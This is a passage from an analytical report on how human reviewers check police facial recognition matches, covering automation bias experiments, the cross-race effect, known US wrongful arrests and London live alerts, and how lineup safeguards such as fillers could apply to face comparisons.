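| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Overall, 74% of participants picked someone in the first task and 57% did so in the second. The scores changed how similar participants rated the faces but not whom they picked. The biographies had a weaker effect on the ratings, but about half of all picks went to the man with the criminal record and about a quarter to the man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison. The researchers suspect that some people noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the timing.

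An investigator may have good reason to consider a suspect's record, but the record is not evidence of whether two photographs show the same face. If it influences a reviewer's comparison and an investigator then weighs it again as part of the case, the record counts twice. The match will look like independent evidence, though it partly repeats what the police already knew.

The effects could be larger in real searches. Most of the candidates did not look very similar to the probe, whereas a large gallery produces much closer lookalikes. The researchers also kept participants who had paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors in a six-item check of what they had seen. However, the participants were not professionals, and the experiment used only one probe and three candidates for each task. None of the lists included the right person, so the experiment could not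 test whether accurate scores would help people find him.

Hiding the scores may not be enough if the search still lists its best match first, as face searches normally do. In 2012 Dror and colleagues secretly shuffled the order of fingerprint search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one.

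### Difficult and hurried comparisons

People rely more on software when they are unsure. Hua and colleagues showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants gave an answer and said whether they were guessing, fairly sure or certain. They then saw the answer from software that was 92.3% accurate and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

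The software raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%. People changed their answers on 17.7% of the pairs they saw for two seconds, 17.0% of those they saw for five seconds and 14.8% of those they saw for ten. Part of that difference was because people who saw the faces only briefly made more errors and so disagreed with the software more often.

Confidence affected whether people switched to the software's answer much more than viewing time did. People who had been guessing switched on 30% of the pairs the software got right and 33% of those it got wrong, while people who had been certain switched on about 7% of both. Those who had been guessing were therefore more willing to follow the software but no better at recognising its mistakes.

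Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of the software's mistakes that people accepted, but the software made only two mistakes at each viewing time, too few for a strong test. An earlier experiment by the same team, with easier faces, found no significant effect of time pressure on reliance. The design may also have encouraged people to follow the software, since they could not look back at the faces as a police reviewer normally can. Their position was closer to that of an officer who glimpses a passer-by after a live alert.

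Similarly, Carragher and Hancock found that the software's answers influenced people more on pairs they found hard, whether those answers were right or wrong. Hard pairs leave more room for improvement, which explains some of the benefit from right answers but not the harm from wrong ones. Hua and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Barragan and colleagues in which people moved further towards the software's answer when surgical masks covered part of the faces.

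### Reliance on software with other-race faces

Other-race faces are usually harder to compare, so reviewers may follow the software more when judging them. If so, they would also be more likely to accept its false matches.

The extra reliance matters because the gap between reviewers would hardly change if the software influenced them all equally. Suppose a reported match lowers everyone's criterion by 0.11, the difference between unlabelled and "same person" pairs in the Maryland experiment. Among the York students who judged Asian faces, false acceptances would rise from 37% to about 41% for white viewers and from 25% to about 29% for Asian viewers. If the match lowered the white viewers' criterion by twice as much, they would accept about 46% of the pairs that showed different people, and the gap would grow from 12 percentage points to 17. The doubling is only an illustration, as these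 experiments provide no estimate of the real difference.

There is also reason to doubt that reliance would rise much. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people followed the software most when they felt unsure. But in Zhou and colleagues' memory experiments, people made more errors with other-race faces, yet felt almost as confident about them as about faces of their own race. Reviewers who do not notice that a comparison is harder may see no reason to seek the software's help, though they would still be less able to judge whether its answer was right.

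The experiments on the software's influence do not show whether people rely on it more when judging other-race faces. Howard and colleagues report that the labels had similar effects on volunteers of different races, but that result does not separate responses to own-race faces from responses to other-race faces. Black and white volunteers could each have relied more on the labels for the other group's faces and still shown the same average effect. Mueller and colleagues used a mixed set of faces and a mixed group of participants, but their main results combine them all.

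The simulated police search comes closest to suggesting a link, because the biographies changed participants' choices about Black faces while the scores did not change their choices about white faces. Most participants were white, and the researchers suggest that the difficulty of cross-race comparisons might have made them more open to bias. But a criminal record may be more persuasive than a score, whatever the race of the face. The racial explanation also fits the similarity ratings poorly, since the information shifted them more for white faces than for Black faces.

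The idea that reviewers rely more on software when judging other-race faces is still a hypothesis. Carragher and Hancock called for research on how people and software perform together with faces of different ethnicities. If the hypothesis is correct, accurate software could narrow the accuracy gap between own-race and other-race decisions by correcting more of the reviewer's errors on other-race faces, but software with a high false match rate for those faces could widen it.

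## What the human check did in known wrongful arrests

Most of the evidence about reviewers in real investigations comes from wrongful arrests that led to a lawsuit or a news report. Much of the detail is in legal complaints, which give only the plaintiff's side. These sources also tend to describe the arrest more fully than the face comparison before it.

### Poor images in Detroit and St Louis

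Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 after software matched him to a poor picture from a security camera. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, prints that picture beside the photograph of Williams and notes that a person would struggle to tell whether they show the same man. Police followed the search with a photo lineup and then held Williams for about 30 hours, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which cites his case in support of a lawsuit by another man, Robert Dillon.

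Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault in the St Louis area that he did not commit. The probe image was a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, which FAS considers too poor for a reliable identification. Police arrested him with nothing to corroborate the match, and he needed two years to clear his name.

The ACLU complaint does not identify who checked either match or describe their training. With images like these, a reviewer's skill at comparing faces may matter less than their willingness to refuse the comparison or to ask for a better picture, an option NYPD staff have.

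### Three arrests in Jacksonville

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon for it the following August. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to the town. Prosecutors dropped the charges after two months.

The ACLU alleges that the probe image was an officer's phone photo of a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The lead officer sent pictures to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search. According to the lead officer's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The lead officer later put that phrase in his arrest warrant application, although a similarity score measures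 only resemblance.

The complaint also alleges that the sergeant did not assess the quality of the image, ask a colleague to check the match, or warn that it was only a lead. It further alleges that he did not tell the lead officer how many other candidates the software had returned or how they had scored. If so, the lead officer saw only one man's photograph and a high score, without the list of other candidates.

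The officer made his own comparison. Dillon recalls him saying by phone that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Reviewers are supposed to look for such features, but the ACLU alleges that the officer never checked the footage for the scar. The image was so poor that it might not have shown one.

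Other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. This is weaker evidence, because the readers can miss a car and Dillon could have travelled another way. The complaint alleges that the officer left both facts and Dillon's denial out of the warrant application, and that he never asked the restaurant for its mobile ordering records, although the suspect seemed to have ordered by phone. The officer did arrange a photo lineup, and the manager picked Dillon.

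The town's police had a written policy that called search results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the department's own "identity determination". The ACLU objects that the policy never defined what that determination involved, so an officer could think a lineup was enough. It also alleges that neither the town's police nor the sheriff's office adequately trained staff in the software's limits. CBS News reports that Dillon was later cleared, but much of the account of what each officer did and didn't do still rests on the complaint.

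The sheriff's office has given its own account of a second case, Jalil Richardson's. The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, lost his job, home and custody of two of his children after police wrongly linked him to the sale of a stolen car. According to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, the police had surveillance video of the sale and a fake Georgia identity card that the seller used. The software gave Richardson a score of 85%.

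In a statement printed in Action News Jax's *JSO*, the sheriff's office said that the investigating patrol officer had used the software. The statement does not mention a review by a specialist. The buyer of the car then picked Richardson from a photo lineup, and so did the buyer's brother, who had been at the sale. One judge signed an arrest warrant. The buyer identified Richardson again at a hearing before a second judge, who also found enough evidence for the arrest. The ACLU complaint leaves out the brother, saying that police took only one further step after the search, a lineup with the buyer.

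Prosecutors also cited the facial recognition match, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). They dropped the case when Richardson's lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina during the sale. By then he had spent nearly three months in jail, more than 50 days of it in Jacksonville. Richardson says nobody had tried to contact him or find out whether he had been in Florida.

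If Richardson closely resembled the seller, even a better reviewer might have accepted the match. The witnesses' identifications were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the software had already selected him for that resemblance. His timesheets were evidence that did not depend on his appearance.

A third Jacksonville case came to light in September 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old man, identified only as Nick, and attributed it to faulty use of facial recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. The lead deputy had charged him with soliciting a child online. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) found that the deputy had relied on the software instead of investigating fully, but had not been dishonest. Prosecutors left her off their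 list of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. That list generally covers dishonesty and arrests, not mistakes, so a list of that kind would not help anyone count mistaken face matches.

### Angela Lipps and the Fargo police

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched for the suspect with Clearview AI, a private service that draws on photographs collected from the internet. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), an opinion site, reports that the image police searched was the photograph on a fake military ID. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) mentions surveillance video of a woman using such an ID to withdraw money, but does not specify which image police searched.

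West Fargo's police chief described the result as a potential suspect with "similar features" to Lipps. His department passed it to Fargo, where a detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts. Pictures of her face could not show where she had been during the frauds. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that her bank records put her in Tennessee at the time.

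Police arrested Lipps in July 2025. According to the Fargo department's timeline, reported in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the match went months without a further check. Lipps first appeared in court in North Dakota on 31 October, but the detective did not learn that she was in the state until 5 December. Her lawyer agreed to an interview on 19 December. Four days later, the police, the prosecutor and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail the next day.

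The dismissal allows prosecutors to refile the charges, and one of her lawyers told Ratanpal that the police had never formally cleared her. Fargo's police chief admitted in March 2026 that the investigation contained errors. Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026). The city has asked the court to dismiss her lawsuit (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*, 2026).

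In Jacksonville Beach, the sergeant's report of a 93% match may have made the result look stronger than it was. West Fargo's wording was more careful, but an innocent woman still went to jail. Telling investigators that a match is uncertain does little good unless someone looks for evidence that could disprove it.

According to the ACLU, police also arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland after an officer had confirmed the software's match by eye. FAS recounts that Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) cites a Washington Post investigation as evidence that officers routinely arrest the software's most likely match without investigating first. Guariglia writes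 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police use of the technology.

### How many cases are known

FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. CBS News put the number at over a dozen in June, and the ACLU complaint, filed in July, refers to 15. New cases explain only part of the difference, because at least 11 of the arrests listed in the complaint were already public by the end of March, according to the dates in the complaint.

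The complaint names 14 people, including Dillon, whose arrests it treats as wrongful. Its total of 15 seems to also include Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug deal in 2015. Lynch maintained that the software had matched the wrong man, but the complaint does not report that anyone cleared him.

Two more cases, Nick's and Alain Vizcay Osorio's, have emerged since July. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). These two cases bring the count to at least 16 by early December 2026, or 17 if Lynch's is included.

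Most of the people in the cases FAS counted were Black, but Lipps is white. An officer also described the Jacksonville Beach suspect as white, though the complaint does not give Dillon's race.

The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since a case becomes known only if someone shows that the match was wrong and makes it public, which can take years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman wanted in Maryland, in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Five of the 14 people the ACLU names, including Williams, Dillon, Richardson and Lipps, were suspected of crimes in another state or hundreds of miles from home. Living far away gave them some chance of proving an alibi, which someone who lives near the crime and was alone at the time might never be able to do.

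The number of correct arrests is just as hard to establish. New York police made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in the first five years they used it, according to FAS. Dividing known wrongful arrests by a total like that would give a very low error rate, but it would assume that every other arrest was correct.

Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not show how often reviewers accept a wrong candidate, because correctly rejecting a lookalike leads to no arrest or lawsuit. Reviewers could make 16 mistakes by accepting 80% of 20 wrong candidates or 0.1% of 16,000.

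The racial make-up of the cases is also hard to interpret without knowing whom the police searched for. If 70% of searches were for Black suspects and the error rate was the same for everyone, about 70% of the people wrongly arrested would be Black. A higher share would suggest unequal error rates, but it would not show whether the difference came from the software, the reviewers or both.

### Live alerts in London

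Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched officers respond to live alerts for the first independent review of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials, published in 2019. They observed a "presumption to intervene", according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. Officers tended to approach the people the system flagged, even when those people did not match anyone on the watchlist.

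The University of Essex calculated that about 80% of the people flagged at the time were false matches, so officers had good reason to doubt an alert. Their behaviour fits automation bias, but the trials were not experiments and could not isolate it as the cause. An officer with a few seconds to decide might also stop someone because a brief conversation seems better than letting a wanted person go.

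Officers held Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, for almost 30 minutes after a false facial recognition alert. Computer Weekly reports that they demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. The documents were better evidence of his identity than any comparison of faces, but they did not quickly end the stop. Thompson went to court to challenge the police force's use of facial recognition.

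The academics Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that an alert alone does not give police the "reasonable suspicion" they need to detain someone, so a person stopped on that basis does not have to say who they are. If they are right, police cannot rely on questioning to correct a poor judgement about the face, and they should not treat silence as confirmation of the match.

The British government's current limit is one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, or about 167 per million faces scanned. This limit does not show how many false alerts an officer would recognise as mistakes, and neither do arrest totals, such as the 100 arrests from fixed cameras that FAS attributes to the Metropolitan Police.

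Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that police should monitor how often officers depart from the system's advice and in what circumstances. A force could do this by recording every alert, whether an officer stopped the person, and who the person turned out to be. If it also recorded the races of both the officer and the person flagged, researchers could check whether officers were worse at dismissing false alerts for people of another race.

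### Separating the cross-race effect from other causes

The American cases are consistent with the cross-race effect, but they are weak evidence for it. The effect depends on the race of the viewer as well as the race of the person in the photograph, and neither the ACLU complaint nor the sheriff's statement about Richardson gives the race of the officers who compared the photographs. If the detective in Lipps's case was also white, the cross-race effect cannot explain that mistake. If a white officer checked the match to Richardson, the effect might have contributed, but so might a strong resemblance.

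Poor images and weak investigations explain a good deal about these wrongful arrests without the cross-race effect. Reviewers of any race could have misjudged the images in the Williams and Gatlin cases. For Dillon, Richardson and Lipps, evidence of where they lived or worked, or what they had bought, should have cast doubt on the match however similar the faces looked. A higher false match rate for Black people could also have contributed.

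To tell these causes apart, police would need to keep records of ordinary searches as well as those that ended badly:

| Possible cause | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Poor probe image | The original image, and a rating of its quality made before the search |
| Software errors or close lookalikes | The full candidate list with scores, the software version and threshold, and the size and racial make-up of the gallery |
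| Cross-race effect | The race of each reviewer and candidate, with every decision to accept or reject |
| Lack of skill or time | The reviewer's training and test results, and the time spent on the comparison |
| Influence of the software or a colleague | What the reviewer knew before deciding, and the reviewer's first answer |
| Weak investigation | Which alibis and other evidence police checked, and when |

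Researchers would also need evidence other than the face to establish who was in the probe image. Otherwise they could not tell which decisions were mistakes.

Some police agencies may not have kept even basic records of their searches. The ACLU alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had no written policy requiring staff to document which images they searched, which algorithm they used or how many candidates it returned. In Lynch's case, detectives conceded during the appeals that they had never received the other candidates' photographs.

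Where the original images survive, researchers could show them to reviewers of several races who do not know the outcome. If nearly everyone accepted the wrong person, the most likely explanation would be the resemblance or the poor image. If acceptance depended on both the reviewer's race and the candidate's, the cross-race effect probably contributed. If almost everyone rejected the match, the original reviewer may have lacked skill or been influenced by what they had been told. Sixteen or so cases are too few to reveal a modest cross-race effect. A reliable estimate would have to come from routine searches, including those in which the reviewer rejected every candidate.

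## Safeguards taken from eyewitness lineups

After a face search produces a candidate, police often show that person's photograph to a witness. In a photo lineup, the witness looks at the suspect's picture among pictures of fillers, people the police know to be innocent, and says whether any of them is the culprit. If the witness picks the suspect, the police seem to have a second piece of evidence that is independent of the software.

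### How a witness can repeat the software's mistake

The software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit, and the witness may pick the same face for the same reason. Fillers are usually chosen to resemble the suspect, which makes this more likely. For example, City of Orlando's *Suspect Identification*, a police policy, describes the fillers in a physical lineup as people who look similar to the suspect. But if the suspect is an innocent lookalike, fillers chosen this way will usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does, as the ACLU argues in Robert Dillon's lawsuit. The innocent person is then the closest match in the lineup to the face the witness remembers.

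A suspect whom police find in another way does not have this disadvantage. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the example of Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly linked to the Madrid bombings through a fingerprint. People with similar fingerprints are not especially likely to have similar faces, so a witness who picked out a suspect found that way would have added new evidence.

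A rough calculation shows how much weaker a witness's identification is as evidence when the suspect was found through a face search. Fitzgerald cites a 2020 review of field studies in which real witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time, or about 5% for each filler if there were five. Suppose witnesses also pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time when that person looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and pick a guilty suspect 50% of the time. An identification is then ten times as likely if the suspect is guilty, which would raise an even chance of guilt to about 91%. Now suppose the search finds an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit, and witnesses pick that person 25% of the time. An identification is then only twice as likely if the suspect is guilty, and would raise an even chance of guilt to 67%.

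The ACLU goes further and says that the witness "merely repeats" the match. That is a fair description of the Robert Williams case in Detroit. According to WGCU (2020), the security guard who picked Williams from a lineup had not seen the theft and was working from the footage, so the guard was in effect another untrained reviewer of the same poor image. The ACLU's description is too strong for a witness who saw the culprit well and might have rejected a lookalike whom the reviewer accepted.

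Beau Burgess's arrest in Florida in August 2025 also followed a lineup. An Orlando officer took a still from body camera footage of a man at a hotel and searched for a match in FACES, the state's face search system. According to Hoodline's *Botched Face ID Over Theme Park Tab Gets Orlando Man Hauled Off* (2026), a summary of local television reports, an employee of the resort then picked a ten-year-old booking photograph of Burgess from six pictures. Police obtained warrants over unpaid bills at two hotels, and a deputy arrested Burgess in a shop's car park.

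The man in the footage wore shorts and had no visible leg tattoos, which Burgess says does not match his appearance. His employer's timecards put him nearly 70 miles away on those days. Prosecutors dropped both cases, but an internal investigation found that the officers had not broken any policy.

Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that mistaken lineup choices contributed to at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests the ACLU knew of in April 2026. Their list leaves out witnesses who rejected a lookalike, so it can't show how often witnesses mistakenly pick one.

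Police may not know that a supposed second identification came from a face search, so one search result could look like several identifications. Yu and Wessler report that in Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the culprit's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation.

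A rule against arresting someone on a face match alone does not solve this problem if a lineup counts as the extra evidence. The sheriff's office that runs FACES told Good Morning America (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology*, 2026) that it was wrong to arrest Dillon solely because of the search. But the officer also had a witness's lineup choice, which his warrant application presented as agreeing with the software. Detroit and Indiana bar arrests based only on a face match and a lineup. Under draft guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which Fitzgerald quotes, police should not rely on an eyewitness as the only corroboration.

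### Which lineup safeguards would help a reviewer

*Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) compares a lineup to an experiment in which police test the idea that their suspect is the culprit. An officer, like an experimenter, can spoil the test by hinting at the expected answer or making it too obvious. The paper's four recommendations cover the choice of fillers, the instructions to the witness, the use of an administrator who does not know which person is the suspect, and a record of the witness's confidence. In 2020, six senior eyewitness researchers kept these and added five more, including that police have evidence against a suspect before they hold a lineup.

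Reviewers can see both faces at once, so safeguards that protect a witness's memory will do little for them. Safeguards against guessing, pressure or hints from other people could still help, because both witnesses and reviewers have to decide how much resemblance is enough.

**Evidence before the lineup.** If police hold lineups on weak suspicion, more of their suspects will be innocent, and a larger share of the witnesses' choices will be wrong. A reviewer can't require prior evidence in the same way, since a search usually produces the first suspicion against anyone on the candidate list. The reviewer can instead ask how likely the gallery is to contain the culprit. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, the share of confirmed matches that were wrong rose from 26% to 76% when that chance fell from one in two to one in ten.

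The rule applies more directly to what police do after the review. In Dillon's case, according to the ACLU, the lead officer asked for licence plate records on 9 January 2024, a colleague held the lineup on 10 January, and an analyst ran the plate search on 12 January. If the police had waited two days for the negative result, they might still have held the lineup, but they would have had a reason to doubt the match before a witness appeared to confirm it.

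The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Eyewitness Identification and Testimony* recommends that an officer from outside the investigation run the lineup, because an officer who knows which picture is the suspect's may unintentionally give it away or react to the witness's choice in a way that makes the witness surer. A person reviewing face matches on a screen often has no administrator, but a detective who asks the reviewer to confirm a particular face can have the same influence. A department could prevent this by sending the reviewer the pictures without the detective's opinion. If the software has selected an innocent person who resembles the culprit, however, the same resemblance may mislead a witness in a lineup, even when the officer running it is neutral.

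**A warning that the culprit may be absent.** Witnesses tend to compare the people in a lineup with one another and choose whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't there. Wells and colleagues call this relative judgement. A warning gives witnesses a reason to reject everyone. Reviewers face the same temptation when they read a candidate list. In the simulated police search described earlier, most participants picked one of the wrong men even though they could answer "none of them".

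Allowing that answer is evidently not enough. A department could also tell reviewers what share of its searches end without a match. This would probably make them more cautious, though no better at telling similar faces apart.

A witness who is unsure at the lineup may be certain by the trial, especially after hearing that police have charged the person. Police can preserve evidence of the original doubt by recording the witness's confidence immediately. The share of American agencies that record confidence at showups, in which police show a witness only one person, fell from 85% in 2013 to 72%, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Nationwide survey*.

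Reviewers could write down their answer and their confidence before hearing anyone else's opinion, so that later agreement wouldn't make a hesitant match look firm. The confidence ratings themselves are less trustworthy. The restaurant manager who picked Dillon wrote at the time that she was 100% sure. If reviewers are as overconfident about other-race faces as the students in the memory experiments by Zhou and colleagues, their ratings may also be a poor way to identify the comparisons most impaired by the cross-race effect.

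The common advice to show lineup photographs one at a time has weaker support. The ACLU criticises the officer who held Dillon's lineup for showing the manager all six photographs together after she had seen them one at a time, because this let her compare the faces. Early research favoured showing them one at a time, and 61% of the agencies in the national survey do so. The National Institute of Justice reports that more recent studies have found no clear advantage to this method, and sometimes a modest benefit from showing the photographs together. There is therefore little basis for requiring reviewers to see candidates one at a time.

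### Adding fillers to a face comparison

Fillers are the lineup safeguard that could help a reviewer most. A witness who picks a filler is mistaken, but police know the filler is innocent and will not make an arrest. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that fair fillers also draw some mistaken choices away from an innocent suspect. An innocent suspect who stands out loses this protection.

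In 2013 Wells, Wilford and Smalarz proposed the filler-control method for forensic comparison. An examiner normally compares a trace from a crime scene with one sample, knowing it is the suspect's. Under the filler-control method, the examiner receives the suspect's sample among fillers from other people, without knowing which is the suspect's. Information about the case then can't bias the examiner towards the suspect. Every choice of a filler is also a known error, so a laboratory can estimate how often its examiners are wrong.

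Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested the method with fingerprints. After a short training video, 347 undergraduates each compared eight crime scene prints with either the suspect's print alone or the suspect's print and three fillers. The suspect's print was a match in half of the comparisons. A fingerprint search system had picked the non-matching prints as close lookalikes, much as face search software does with faces. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 105 forensic science students, nearly half of whom had no training in fingerprints.

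| Decision | Undergraduates: no fillers | Three fillers | Forensic students: no fillers | Three fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an innocent suspect's print | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Picked a filler when the suspect was innocent | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Accepted a guilty suspect's print | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Picked a filler when the suspect was guilty | – | 40.8% | – | 35.2% |

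With fillers, the undergraduates matched almost two-thirds fewer innocent suspects, but they also made over two-fifths fewer correct matches. If choosing a filler counts as rejecting the suspect, their sensitivity was about 0.83 with and without fillers, while their criterion rose from about −0.05 to 0.70. For decisions about the suspect, fillers had much the same effect as telling people to demand a closer resemblance. The forensic students' sensitivity was slightly higher with fillers (1.17 compared with 0.95), but the difference could be due to chance.

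Fillers exposed errors and hid which print was the suspect's, which an instruction to be stricter would not have done. They also made a match to the suspect stronger evidence of guilt. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, about 74% of the undergraduates' matches to a suspect were correct with fillers, compared with 65% without them. However, a "no match" answer became weaker evidence of innocence.

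The method did not reduce overconfidence, which was one of its intended purposes. Rath and colleagues told participants whenever they had picked a filler, expecting this to make them less confident. But participants were more overconfident with fillers than without them, and their confidence did not become more realistic as the session went on. A department that tells reviewers about their filler errors should not assume that this will make them more careful.

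### How much protection fillers could give

Suppose a reviewer makes a wrong choice in 21% of reviews in which the culprit is absent, the rate for the closest lookalikes in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. If the reviewer sees the candidate with five fillers who resemble the probe just as closely, the wrong choices should spread evenly over the six faces. Only 3.5% of reviews would then end with a match to the innocent candidate. In another 17.5%, the reviewer would choose a filler, which exposes the error.

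This example is optimistic because it keeps the total at 21%, even though six lookalikes give the reviewer six chances to find a convincing face. If each face had a separate 21% chance of looking good enough, the reviewer would pick someone in about 76% of reviews, and the candidate in about 12.6%. The undergraduates' results with fingerprints fell between these two models. Adding three fillers raised their total wrong choices from 35.7% to 73.3%. Rath and colleagues found that they chose the innocent suspect 13.2% of the time, compared with the 8.9% expected from a fixed total and about 21% from separate chances. For a face reviewer with five equally close fillers, a figure between 3.5% and 12.6% is therefore more realistic than 3.5%.

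The gain also shrinks if the candidate looks more like the culprit than the fillers do. The table keeps the total at 21% to show this effect alone.

| Chance of picking the candidate, compared with each filler | Candidate picked | A filler picked |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Twice as high | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Five times as high | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Reviewer never picks a filler | 21.0% | 0% |

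Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, studied the same problem with a computer model of eyewitness memory. In one set of simulations, the innocent suspect shared 75% of the culprit's features. Adding more fillers helped the simulated witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones when the fillers shared 60% of the culprit's features. When the fillers shared 30% or none, adding more did not help, even though it can make a procedure look more careful.

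A face search makes good fillers especially hard to find, because the candidate may be the closest lookalike among millions of people. *Does filler database size influence identification accuracy?* reports an experiment in which software chose the fillers from databases of 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 photographs. Larger databases produced fillers who looked more like the suspect, but with these fillers, witnesses made fewer correct identifications and picked fillers more often.

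Even a filler database of 125,000 photographs may be too small for a police search. Most of the five best fillers from a database that size would resemble the probe about as much as the lookalikes in Edakoth and colleagues' middle band, which volunteers accepted about 10% of the time. The best stranger from a gallery of a million would be at the upper edge of the hardest band, which the volunteers accepted 21% of the time. The candidate would then be at least twice as likely to be picked as a typical filler, as in the second row of the table.

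To get closer fillers, a department would need to search a collection about as large as the original gallery for people who resemble the probe instead of the candidate. It could not use the next faces on the candidate list, since one of them might be the culprit. The fillers would need a firm alibi, such as having been in prison at the time of the crime. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* explores generating fillers with artificial intelligence. A generated face can't belong to the culprit, though reviewers might learn to spot which faces are generated.

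Fillers could cause police to miss many more offenders. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, reviewers without fillers confirmed 302 right matches and 105 wrong ones. If fillers changed their decisions in the same proportions as the undergraduates' decisions about fingerprints, reviewers would confirm about 172 right matches and 39 wrong ones. The share of confirmed matches that were wrong would fall from 26% to about 18%, but the police would lose about two right matches for every wrong one they avoided. The true ratio could be better or worse, because the proportions come from students comparing fingerprints.

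Police would also need a rule for what happens after a reviewer picks a filler. If they keep asking other reviewers until someone picks the candidate, they lose much of the protection. If three reviewers each independently have a 3.5% chance of picking an innocent candidate, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Lineup researchers advise against repeated identification attempts with the same witness. For a face comparison, police could decide in advance how many people will review it and count every answer, including filler picks.

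### Choosing fillers across race

The cross-race effect can distort judgements of whether the fillers look enough like the culprit. If white officers have the same difficulty as the white students in York, one who chooses fillers for an Asian suspect might accept faces that an Asian person would find clearly different from the suspect's. The suspect could then stand out to an Asian witness in a lineup that looks fair to the officer.

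Fillers of the same broad race as the suspect may still not look similar enough to the suspect. In an experiment with 600 participants, *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias* found that witnesses identified Black suspects more often when the fillers' visible racial features did not match the suspect's. Having more stereotypically African features did not in itself make a suspect more likely to be identified. The risk came from standing out, so whoever chooses the fillers can reduce it by choosing people whose features match the suspect's.

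Software could choose the fillers instead, but some algorithms are also worse at distinguishing between different people in certain groups. A department could check its method by running searches for volunteers who are not in the gallery, so that every candidate is innocent. It would place each candidate among five fillers and ask people of several races which face looks most like the probe. If they chose the candidate much more than one time in six, the fillers would not resemble the probe closely enough. If only people of the candidate's own race did so, the fillers would seem close enough only to reviewers of other races.

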